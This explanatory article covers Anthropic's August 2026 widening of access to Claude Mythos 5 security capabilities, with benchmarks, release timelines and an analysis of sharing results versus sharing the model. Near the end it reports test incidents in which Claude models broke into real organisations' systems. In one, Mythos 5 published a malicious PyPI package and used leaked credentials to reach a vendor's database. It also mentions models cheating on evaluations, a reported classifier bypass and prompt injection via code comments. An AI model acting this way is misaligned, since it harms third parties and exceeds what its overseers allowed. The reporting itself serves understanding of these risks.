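# Anthropic's August 2026 expansion of Claude Mythos 5 to more cyber defenders

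## What did Anthropic announce on 21 August 2026, and what led up to it?

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of language models. In the summer of 2026, its strongest model for security work was Claude Mythos 5, which could find software flaws and build attacks on them better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic therefore let only a small group of vetted organisations use it. On 21 August 2026, the company widened access to those abilities, though most of the people affected got access to the model's output and not to the model itself.

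Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out four measures. Claude Security, a hosted product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, switched its scans to Mythos 5. Security companies that work with Anthropic would build Mythos 5 into their own products. A new Defender Advantage Fund (0xDAF) would provide $35 million in Claude usage credits for securing open-source software. Anthropic would also expand its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which relaxes some of Claude's blocks on hacking-related work for security professionals who apply and pass its checks.

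Only the scanning took effect that day, as the technology news site TNW pointed out in *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). It was available only to organizations that paid for Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's corporate plan. The partner products were "coming soon", the fund had no named recipients, and the changes to the CVP were due "in the coming weeks".

### Some security terms

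A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something its owner did not allow. (The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, but the August measures concern flaws in code.) Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely.

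An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. An earlier Mythos model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an attacker with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. None of the flaws had to be enough for this on its own, and much of the skill in exploitation lies in combining such flaws.

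A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects a system only once it is installed, and NIST's definition of patch management includes deploying, installing and verifying patches.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes open-source software as software that "anyone can access, modify, and distribute". Companies build it into their own products, so one flaw can appear in thousands of places. FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, had a flaw for 16 years that automated tests missed despite running the faulty line about five million times. Volunteers or small foundations often maintain projects like these, which is why Anthropic singled them out for a fund.

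Dual-use work is security work that helps both defenders and attackers. A standard example is writing an exploit, which a defender does to prove that a flaw is serious and a criminal does to break in. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguishes such work from activities with almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. By default, Anthropic blocks requests for both on Opus and Sonnet, the Claude models below the Mythos class. For members of the CVP, it lifts blocks on dual-use work but still blocks the other activities.

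Anthropic enforces these blocks with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and stop it from answering when a request looks dangerous. These classifiers account for nearly all of the difference between the public and restricted versions of Mythos 5.

### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos models from the start. On 7 April 2026 it announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, together with a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme gave selected organisations direct access to the model, meaning they could prompt it themselves and read its raw output. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up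 to $100 million in usage credits to the project and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the new model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon. If the owners of important software could search it for flaws with the best available tool, they might fix the worst ones before attackers had anything comparable.

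On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries were joining the project. The expansion increased the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

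That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. In the same post, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools, at least a thousand times as many. Adding partners in batches of 150 was never going to reach that many. The August measures make most sense as an attempt to reach some of those other defenders without vetting each of them to the Glasswing standard.

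One alternative was to release the model to everyone with good enough safeguards, and Anthropic's statements about whether such safeguards existed changed within a week. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released a Mythos-class model to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough.

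The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The earlier post called for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders through. The safeguards Anthropic shipped a week later were strong but, by its own account, not very precise. The public could use the model for programming, research and office work, but the classifiers blocked most of its security abilities for attackers and defenders alike.

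### One model, released twice

Anthropic released the public model, Claude Fable 5, on the same day as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes them as two configurations of a single model with the same weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Fable 5 therefore has the same hacking knowledge as Mythos 5, but classifiers restrict users' access to it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber classifiers and limited who could use the model. At launch, only customers who already had Mythos Preview, chiefly the Glasswing partners, could upgrade, and they paid less than half the old price.

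The cyber check on Fable 5 works in two stages. A probe, a lightweight detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic. Exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to a second system, a language model trained as a classifier. The combined results from both systems determine whether the conversation is blocked.

In Anthropic's own web, desktop and mobile apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the request instead, and the app told the user about the switch. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), described this as handing risky requests to a model without the reasoning ability to complete them. Developers who called Fable 5 from their own programs got a refusal with a stated reason by default, but they could opt in to the automatic switch or write their own.

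At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking, so it badly understates how often a security team would trigger them. A better guide is ExploitBench, a test in the system card in which models try to build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5, but took an average of 27 turns to do so, which let some of the work through before the block. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on security tasks, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 was giving the answers.

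Opus 4.8 also blocked some dual-use work. A professional tester outside Glasswing who asked Fable 5 for an exploit would reach Opus 4.8 instead, which might also block the request unless the tester's organisation belonged to the CVP. Anthropic advised people doing dual-use work to skip Fable 5 and use Opus 4.8 through the CVP. This was workable, but it left verified professionals with the company's second-best model.

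### The summer interruption

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

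Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As a result, defenders who relied on the public model had a slightly worse tool for security work in July than in early June.

### What each measure offered in August

The change to Claude Security gave a defender outside Glasswing the most immediate benefit. In June the product had run on public models such as Opus 4.8, so in August existing customers kept a familiar tool and got a much stronger model inside it, at ordinary usage rates and with no separate add-on to buy. What they did not get was Mythos 5 for anything else. When a customer moved on from the scan to repairing a flaw interactively, the repair ran on whichever models the customer already had. (Mythos 5 has since given way to newer versions.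 By Anthropic's page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Security now runs on that model.)

Anthropic hoped the partner products would reach people who would never open a Claude product, such as the staff who defend hospitals, utilities and banks with tools from specialist security firms. Many of those firms already sold products that ran on Opus. A user of a partner product would press a button and receive, for example, a list of suggested patches, but could not ask the underlying model for an exploit. Anthropic argued that providing only these results carries much less risk than giving users direct access to the model. It described the work as early, named no partners and gave no date.

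The Defender Advantage Fund was the largest sum in the announcement, but it provides Claude usage instead of cash. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants in three areas: patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects could copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. TNW objected that "credits are not maintainers", since a fund of this kind helps projects that already have people to do the work. The objection seems right, but how serious it is depends on how much of a maintainer's work the model can take over, and the announcement included no evidence on that.

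Anthropic's description of the CVP was easy to misread. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the new permission for triage (sorting reported flaws by urgency) and validation (checking that they are real) applied to Opus and Sonnet, with Mythos-class access to follow. Anthropic itself gave triage and validation as examples of what members would be able to do on Mythos-class models, and said only that Opus and Sonnet would block less. On either reading, a team that applied on 21 August was applying for fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, with Mythos-class access promised for later. Direct access to Mythos 5 still ran through Glasswing. Anthropic said it was continuing to expand Glasswing with the US government, for protectors of critical infrastructure that met strict security requirements.

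| Measure | Who could use it | What they received | Status on 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security scans on Mythos 5 | Claude Enterprise customers | A list of findings, each with a category of weakness, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix | Live, as a public beta |
| Mythos 5 in partners' products | Customers of participating security firms | A specific output, such as a suggested patch or a security alert | In development, with no date |
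| Defender Advantage Fund (0xDAF) | Organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software | A share of $35 million in Claude credits | Announced, with recipients still to come |
| Expansion of the CVP | Security teams that pass Anthropic's verification | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, then some defensive work on Mythos-class models | Promised for the following weeks; the existing programme for Opus and Sonnet was open |

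## How strong is Mythos 5 at hacking, and how long a lead did it give defenders?

The August measures were worthwhile only if Mythos 5 could do things that publicly available models could not. In June it could, especially in building exploits. By the end of September, an OpenAI model had beaten its score on the main exploit test, and models that anyone can download were not far behind.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

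ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on each one. The model receives a version of the engine that contains the flaw, and the patch that fixes it. It earns points for up to 16 steps, from crashing the engine, through reading and writing off-limits memory, to running arbitrary code. Automatic checks rerun each exploit on several random memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by hard-coding an address that happened to work once. Such checks matter because AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found models cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

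In Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps and got as far as running its own code on more than half of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 34%. The 78% comes from runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, but this raised the average only from 10.44 steps to 10.75. Who runs the test may matter more. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes an OpenAI table that gives the older Mythos Preview 74.2%, while Anthropic's card gives it 69%.

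A second exploit test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, uses crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model has to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts. The public model Opus 4.8 often got partway, but turned its foothold into a full exploit in only 8.8% of attempts. (Neither model was attacking a complete browser. The test runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, so a real attacker would need at least one more flaw.)

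In both of these tests, the model starts with a flaw to work on. CyberGym is closer to searching for one, because the model gets a general description of each weakness and has to reproduce it. The test covers 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of them on its first try, only about six percentage points more than Opus 4.8 and slightly less than the 85.6% reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

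One reason for the small gap is that CyberGym has become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said the same of many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, where scores were so close to the maximum that a large difference in ability hardly showed. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test is harder because the model gets an entry point into fully patched open-source software but no hint about where to look. Mythos 5 caused a memory error in 80% of about 830 cases, against 61.5% for Opus 4.8. It took full control of the program's execution in only 13 cases.

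| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build an exploit for a known Chrome flaw (share of steps completed) | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a full exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without hints and crash the program | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |

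The scores suggest that Mythos 5 was far better than public models at building exploits and moderately better at finding flaws. Claude Security customers get a list of flaws, so the OSS-Fuzz row is probably the best guide to how much the August switch helped them. It is only a rough guide, because the test counts memory errors in open-source projects, and a typical company's code has many other kinds of flaw.

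### Attacking a whole network

An intruder in a company's network has to move from machine to machine, stealing passwords and exploiting one weakness after another. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds simulated networks and gives the model a starting point and a goal. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

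Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, according to AISI. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Preview finished the hack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

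Mythos 5 did not improve on this. Early versions that AISI tested before the June release finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and never finished "Cooling Tower". On a new network called "Doing Life", which adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, no model had reached the end. Mythos 5 got to step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI concluded that Mythos 5, like Preview, could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. No one defended any of the test networks or acted on the alarms that the software recorded.

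By December two OpenAI models had gone well beyond this. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's paper on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network whose design had gone through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

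Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives three caveats: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI had not yet run any Mythos model on Zero Energy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result cannot settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead in December, but it does show that Mythos 5's June performance was no longer close to the limit of what AI could do.

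### How quickly newer models overtook it

OpenAI was never far behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI found GPT-5.5 roughly as good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI later said that people who called the two models equal were looking at an earlier version of Preview, and that the April version was much better at developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 73.5% on ExploitBench by OpenAI's figures, just under Mythos Preview and a little further behind Mythos 5. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100%. AISI was publishing tests of that model by 28 September, five weeks after Anthropic's August announcement.

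Anthropic's own models improved just as quickly. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 had followed by 11 November. Anthropic did not publish Mythos 5 scores for the two cyber tests it used to compare the newer models, but Mythos 5.2 scored much higher than 5.1 on both. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a complete attack and recover from its own mistakes, the score rose from 61.7% to 76.3%. On CVE Rediscovery, which, judging by its name, tests whether a model can find publicly known flaws, it rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. With its safeguards off, even Opus 5.5, from the tier below Mythos, beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests.

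CyScenarioBench is safer for comparing models from one company than for comparing companies, because each laboratory's score comes from its own set of tasks. The same table from Anthropic lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the 15-point gap could reflect easier tasks or a better model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's average on the test rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also set both models challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those Irregular rated hard and none of those in the firm's top category.

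### The head-start argument

Why would a temporary lead help, if everyone gets the same ability in the end? The reasoning behind Glasswing and the August expansion has three premises:

1. Defenders get a new hacking ability before attackers have anything comparable.
2. They use that time to find the flaws that attackers would later find with the same ability.
3. They patch those flaws, and users install the patches, before the time runs out.

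If all three hold, attackers who catch up will find less to attack than if everyone had got the ability on the same day. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed models and downloadable ones a "preparation time" for defenders.

On this basis, Anthropic wrote in May that Glasswing gives the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage", and in June it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The three premises support only the first claim, because the lead they describe is temporary. The case for a permanent advantage needs something more, such as developers using these models to catch flaws before they release their software, which Anthropic expects to happen. Attackers would then have no chance to exploit those flaws.

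The third premise is the most doubtful. Anthropic itself warned in May of an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. A later experiment also suggests that the lead on a flaw in open-source software can end on the day its fix becomes public. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code some time before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox by giving such fixes to GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this does not need a model good enough to discover the flaw.

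The first premise depends on who the attackers are. OpenAI's best models were stronger than Mythos 5 by the autumn, but a criminal using the public versions would have to get past their safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a bigger worry. Their developers cannot monitor or ban users, who can remove the safeguards. Some have few safeguards to begin with. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found that the safeguards on Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 allowed help with developing exploits. Mythos 5's lead over open-weight models therefore matters most.

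### How much of the lead was left in August?

AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, but on simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A full run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half as much as with either Opus model.

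On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put the planned release one week after Anthropic's August expansion. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months before.

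Suppose that lag holds for the Mythos models too. Adding it to their release dates gives the following line.

| Date | Event | Distance from 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | First Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview | 136 days before |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | 73 days before |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers get Mythos 5 scans | – |
| 7 October to 7 November | Open-weight models reach Preview's level, at a lag of 6 to 7 months | 47 to 78 days after |
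| 2 December | Earliest date in Anthropic's forecast for rivals | 103 days after |
| 9 December to 9 January 2027 | Open-weight models reach Mythos 5's level, at the same lag | 110 to 141 days after |
| 2 June 2027 | Latest date in the forecast | 285 days after |

By this estimate, an organisation that first got Mythos 5 scans in August had about 16 to 20 weeks before attackers could download an equally strong model, while a Glasswing partner that started in April had eight or nine months. The August customer's lead may have been only 7 to 11 weeks, counting from Preview, which already had much of Mythos 5's ability in April. Mythos 5 was barely better than Preview at finding flaws and no better on AISI's networks.

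The lag could also turn out longer. Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis. AISI warned that its own estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 does not settle this. Six to seven months before late October is late March or April, a range that starts before Preview's announcement and ends after it, so GLM-5.3 could be about as good as Preview or well short of it. If open-weight developers have to make up the extra seven months at the ordinary pace, they would reach Preview's level only around May 2027.

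On 2 June, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was faster, and GPT-6 Astra arrived well within six months. For the others, that 6-to-12-month period had only just begun in early December. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's chief executive promised a Mythos-class GLM before the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai has obvious reasons to make such a promise, but the date fits the 6-to-7-month lag well.

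The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and the model's weights became public on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it was only 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If its hacking skills had kept pace with its general ability, the lead from June would already have been gone. But Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, and TNW reported that this cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Removing the material may have given defenders a little time, but a model that scores 81% can still do harm, and other developers don't have to remove such material.

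*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October that became known as "Black October". Lambert's best guess was that more people were working behind the scenes to patch the internet. Some people thought the attacks had already started, and the timing fits the estimate for when open-weight models would reach Preview's level. But a disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, which defenders with better tools would also do.

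These dates apply only to flaws that Mythos 5 could find. Mythos 5.2, which has since taken over the scans, can presumably find flaws that Mythos 5 missed, and if open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months, they would not match it until May or June 2027. Each new model gives defenders a lead on a new set of flaws, provided they keep scanning and can keep up with the repairs. An organisation that scanned once in August and stopped would get only the first lead, and one that was waiting for the partner products was losing some of that lead each week.

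## Why might sharing the model's results be safer than sharing the model?

With so little of the lead left, the quickest way to help defenders would have been to give all of them the model. Anthropic held back because the same abilities serve attackers, which is also the reason that Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives for the blocks on its public models. The August measures tried to get around the problem by handing out what the model produces. The argument has four steps:

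1. The risk is highest where a user has direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm.
2. A product that returns only one kind of output, such as a patch or an alert, leaves the user almost nothing to steer.
3. That output helps defenders much more than it helps attackers.
4. Anthropic can therefore send results to many people whom it could not trust with the model.

Anthropic stated the first two steps and the conclusion but left out the third step, without which the argument fails. A product that returned only working exploits would also give users no way to steer the model, but it wouldn't be safe. Safety therefore depends as much on what the product returns as on who can type into it.

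The design also leaves Anthropic with much less to review. When people use a model directly, Anthropic has to either vet each person or use a classifier that can tell honest requests for an exploit from criminal ones, even though the two can be worded identically. If a product's maker writes the instructions in advance, Anthropic can review the product once, however many customers it has.

Even before August, some results had reached people who didn't have the model. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that in May the company revised an earlier position and let Mythos users share information about threats with others who might have similar vulnerabilities. But they got it only if a Glasswing partner chose to share it. With Claude Security, any Claude Enterprise customer can get results about its own code without knowing a partner.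 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the customer doesn't have to belong to the CVP either.

### The same flaw, with the model and with a tool

A hypothetical company makes software that hospitals use to store X-ray images. When the program opens an image, it uses the length given at the start of the file without checking it against the memory it has set aside. Someone who sends a file with a false length could overwrite other parts of the program's memory and perhaps take over the machine.

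An engineer with direct access shows Mythos the code and asks what is wrong. The model points to the line and suggests adding a check. The engineer can then ask for an exploit, ask for a more reliable one, and ask whether other image programs contain the same mistake. An honest engineer may have good reasons to ask for all of this, but the same requests give a dishonest one an exploit and a list of programs to attack.

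Now suppose the engineer has only a patching tool that runs on Mythos. The engineer selects the code and starts the tool, which sends Mythos instructions that the tool's maker wrote beforehand. The tool then returns a suggested patch that adds the missing check. To confirm that the flaw was real, Mythos may have worked out how to exploit it, but the tool does not show the engineer that work.

| What the user ends up with | Direct access | Patching tool |
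|---|---|---|
| The location of the flaw | Yes | Yes, because the patch changes the faulty lines |
| A suggested fix | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of how an attack would work | Yes | Only if the tool's maker includes one |
| A working exploit | Yes, on request | No |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Yes | No |
| Flaws in other software | Yes, on request | Only if the user can run the tool on that software |

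Without an exploit, an honest engineer also has a harder time convincing a manager that the flaw is urgent and proving that the patch stops the attack. This would matter to a bank with its own team of testers, but probably not to a small supplier that has never employed a tester and so had no way of using an exploit. Anthropic had the most trouble reaching such suppliers through Glasswing.

### Mythos inside other companies' products

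The partner products Anthropic announced in August follow the same design as the patching tool. Mythos would run in the background on a task the partner defined, and the customer would work through an interface built for that task. Someone monitoring a hospital's network might see a short list of alerts worth investigating and not know which model produced it.

Anthropic published rules for such offerings in October, on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*. Membership covers only an organisation's own security work. A member that wants to use Mythos for its customers needs separate approval for each product or service, which the rules divide into three categories.

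In a managed service, the security company's own staff use Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer never prompts the model and sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

In a constrained product, customers operate the software but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these products only for defensive work, such as responding to incidents or checking reported flaws. It also requires data retention, so that it has records to examine for misuse. Some CVP members are exempt from retention for their internal work, but constrained products still require it.

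An unconstrained product is any other product that customers use, such as an assistant that lets them write their own prompts. In early December, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for unconstrained products.

As in the August argument, the distinction is who can steer the model. But the "results" of a managed service can cover a lot. Anthropic limits constrained products, but not managed services, to defensive work. A firm approved for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, could presumably use Mythos to attack a client's network and then give the client a report on how it got in. That report counts as a result, even though it may describe a complete attack. It is acceptable because a professional checked it and it concerns the client's own network.

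A company that offers a managed service has to explain in its application who operates the model and what customers receive. Applicants for either kind of offering have to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept a partner agreement. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A company that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

Anthropic named no partners in August, and the companies that the press has linked to its security work mostly have arrangements other than shipping a product of their own. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported a week before the expansion that ArmorCode, a security company, had joined the CVP, but the access was for its own research and engineering teams. SecurityWeek quoted executives at Deloitte, BCG and Infosys on their work with an earlier version of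 Claude Security, but in that work consultants help clients with Anthropic's product.

The closest thing to a joint offering is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic announced on 8 October in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026). It gives the people who protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport networks frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research, which is much more than a patch or an alert. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026), the programme is meant to combine these with the expertise of security companies. None of these arrangements is a named product containing Mythos that a hospital could simply buy. For now, Anthropic's rules are the best guide to what customers of such a product would receive.

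### What an attacker could learn from a result

The argument's weak point is its unstated third step, that results help defenders much more than attackers. This is clearly true of an alert, which describes suspicious activity on the customer's own network and is nearly useless to anyone else. It is less clearly true of the other outputs.

A patch shows which lines were wrong, and in Lee's Firefox experiment that was enough for a downloadable model to build working exploits. Those fixes were already public, but a patch from a Mythos tool could be more valuable to an attacker because at first only the tool's customer has it.

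Anthropic's argument used patches and alerts as examples, but the product it turned on that day returns detailed findings, which reveal more. A good explanation of a flaw saves an attacker the work of finding it. The attacker still has to build the exploit, which is where Mythos 5 had its largest advantage over public models, so withholding the exploit is still an important protection, though it becomes less effective each month as other models improve.

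The harm from a leaked result also depends on whose code it concerns. If the X-ray company wrote the faulty code, the flaw exists only in its own product, and the company can fix it and send customers an update. If the code comes from an open-source library, anyone who has the result also knows something about every other program that uses the library, and the owners of those programs may be slow to fix them. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, expected that in the near term attackers with AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

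The safety of sharing results therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic means when it says Claude Security scans code "you own". Ownership is less clear for open source than for private code, because anyone may copy open source into their own repository. An attacker with a Claude Enterprise account could copy a popular library and scan it. An honest company could get the same finding unintentionally, because its product probably contains dozens of such libraries.

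The second step also has a flaw, because a scanner's user can still influence the model. The user cannot write the prompt but does choose the code, and the model reads all of it, including comments in plain English. Someone could plant text there that looks like instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The fixed interface limits what such an attack can achieve, because the output still has to take the form of a finding or a patch.

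Anthropic could reply in three ways. First, the product limits use to accepting a repository and returning a set form of output, and it gives no access to Mythos anywhere else. Second, there is monitoring, as Anthropic wrote that it and its partners have abuse prevention measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope. Third, users who break the terms of use could lose access.

Scope limits are the strongest of these, since they work even on a customer who means harm. Terms of use deter companies that have a reputation and a contract to lose, but do little to stop a thief with a stolen login. Monitoring could fill that gap, but outsiders have to take it on trust because the August announcement did not describe the controls technically. It did not explain how Anthropic checks that a customer has the rights to the code, or whether anything would happen if one account scanned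 fifty unrelated open-source projects in a week.

Still, an attacker who wanted to use the scanner would have to become an Enterprise customer or impersonate one, send the target code to Anthropic, leave a trail of billing and account records, and then build the exploit with some other model. Someone who already has that other model might prefer to do the whole job in private. Anthropic's argument seems sound for patches and alerts on a customer's own code, but for detailed findings in widely shared software it depends on the monitoring working.

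### Harm with no malicious user

All of this assumes that the danger comes from the user, but over the summer of 2026 Anthropic published several accounts of Claude models doing damage when nobody had asked them to harm a real target.

On 30 July, three weeks before the expansion, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, built the test environment. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

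In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, and examined the first three in depth. The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. Once online, the model opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security vendor's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

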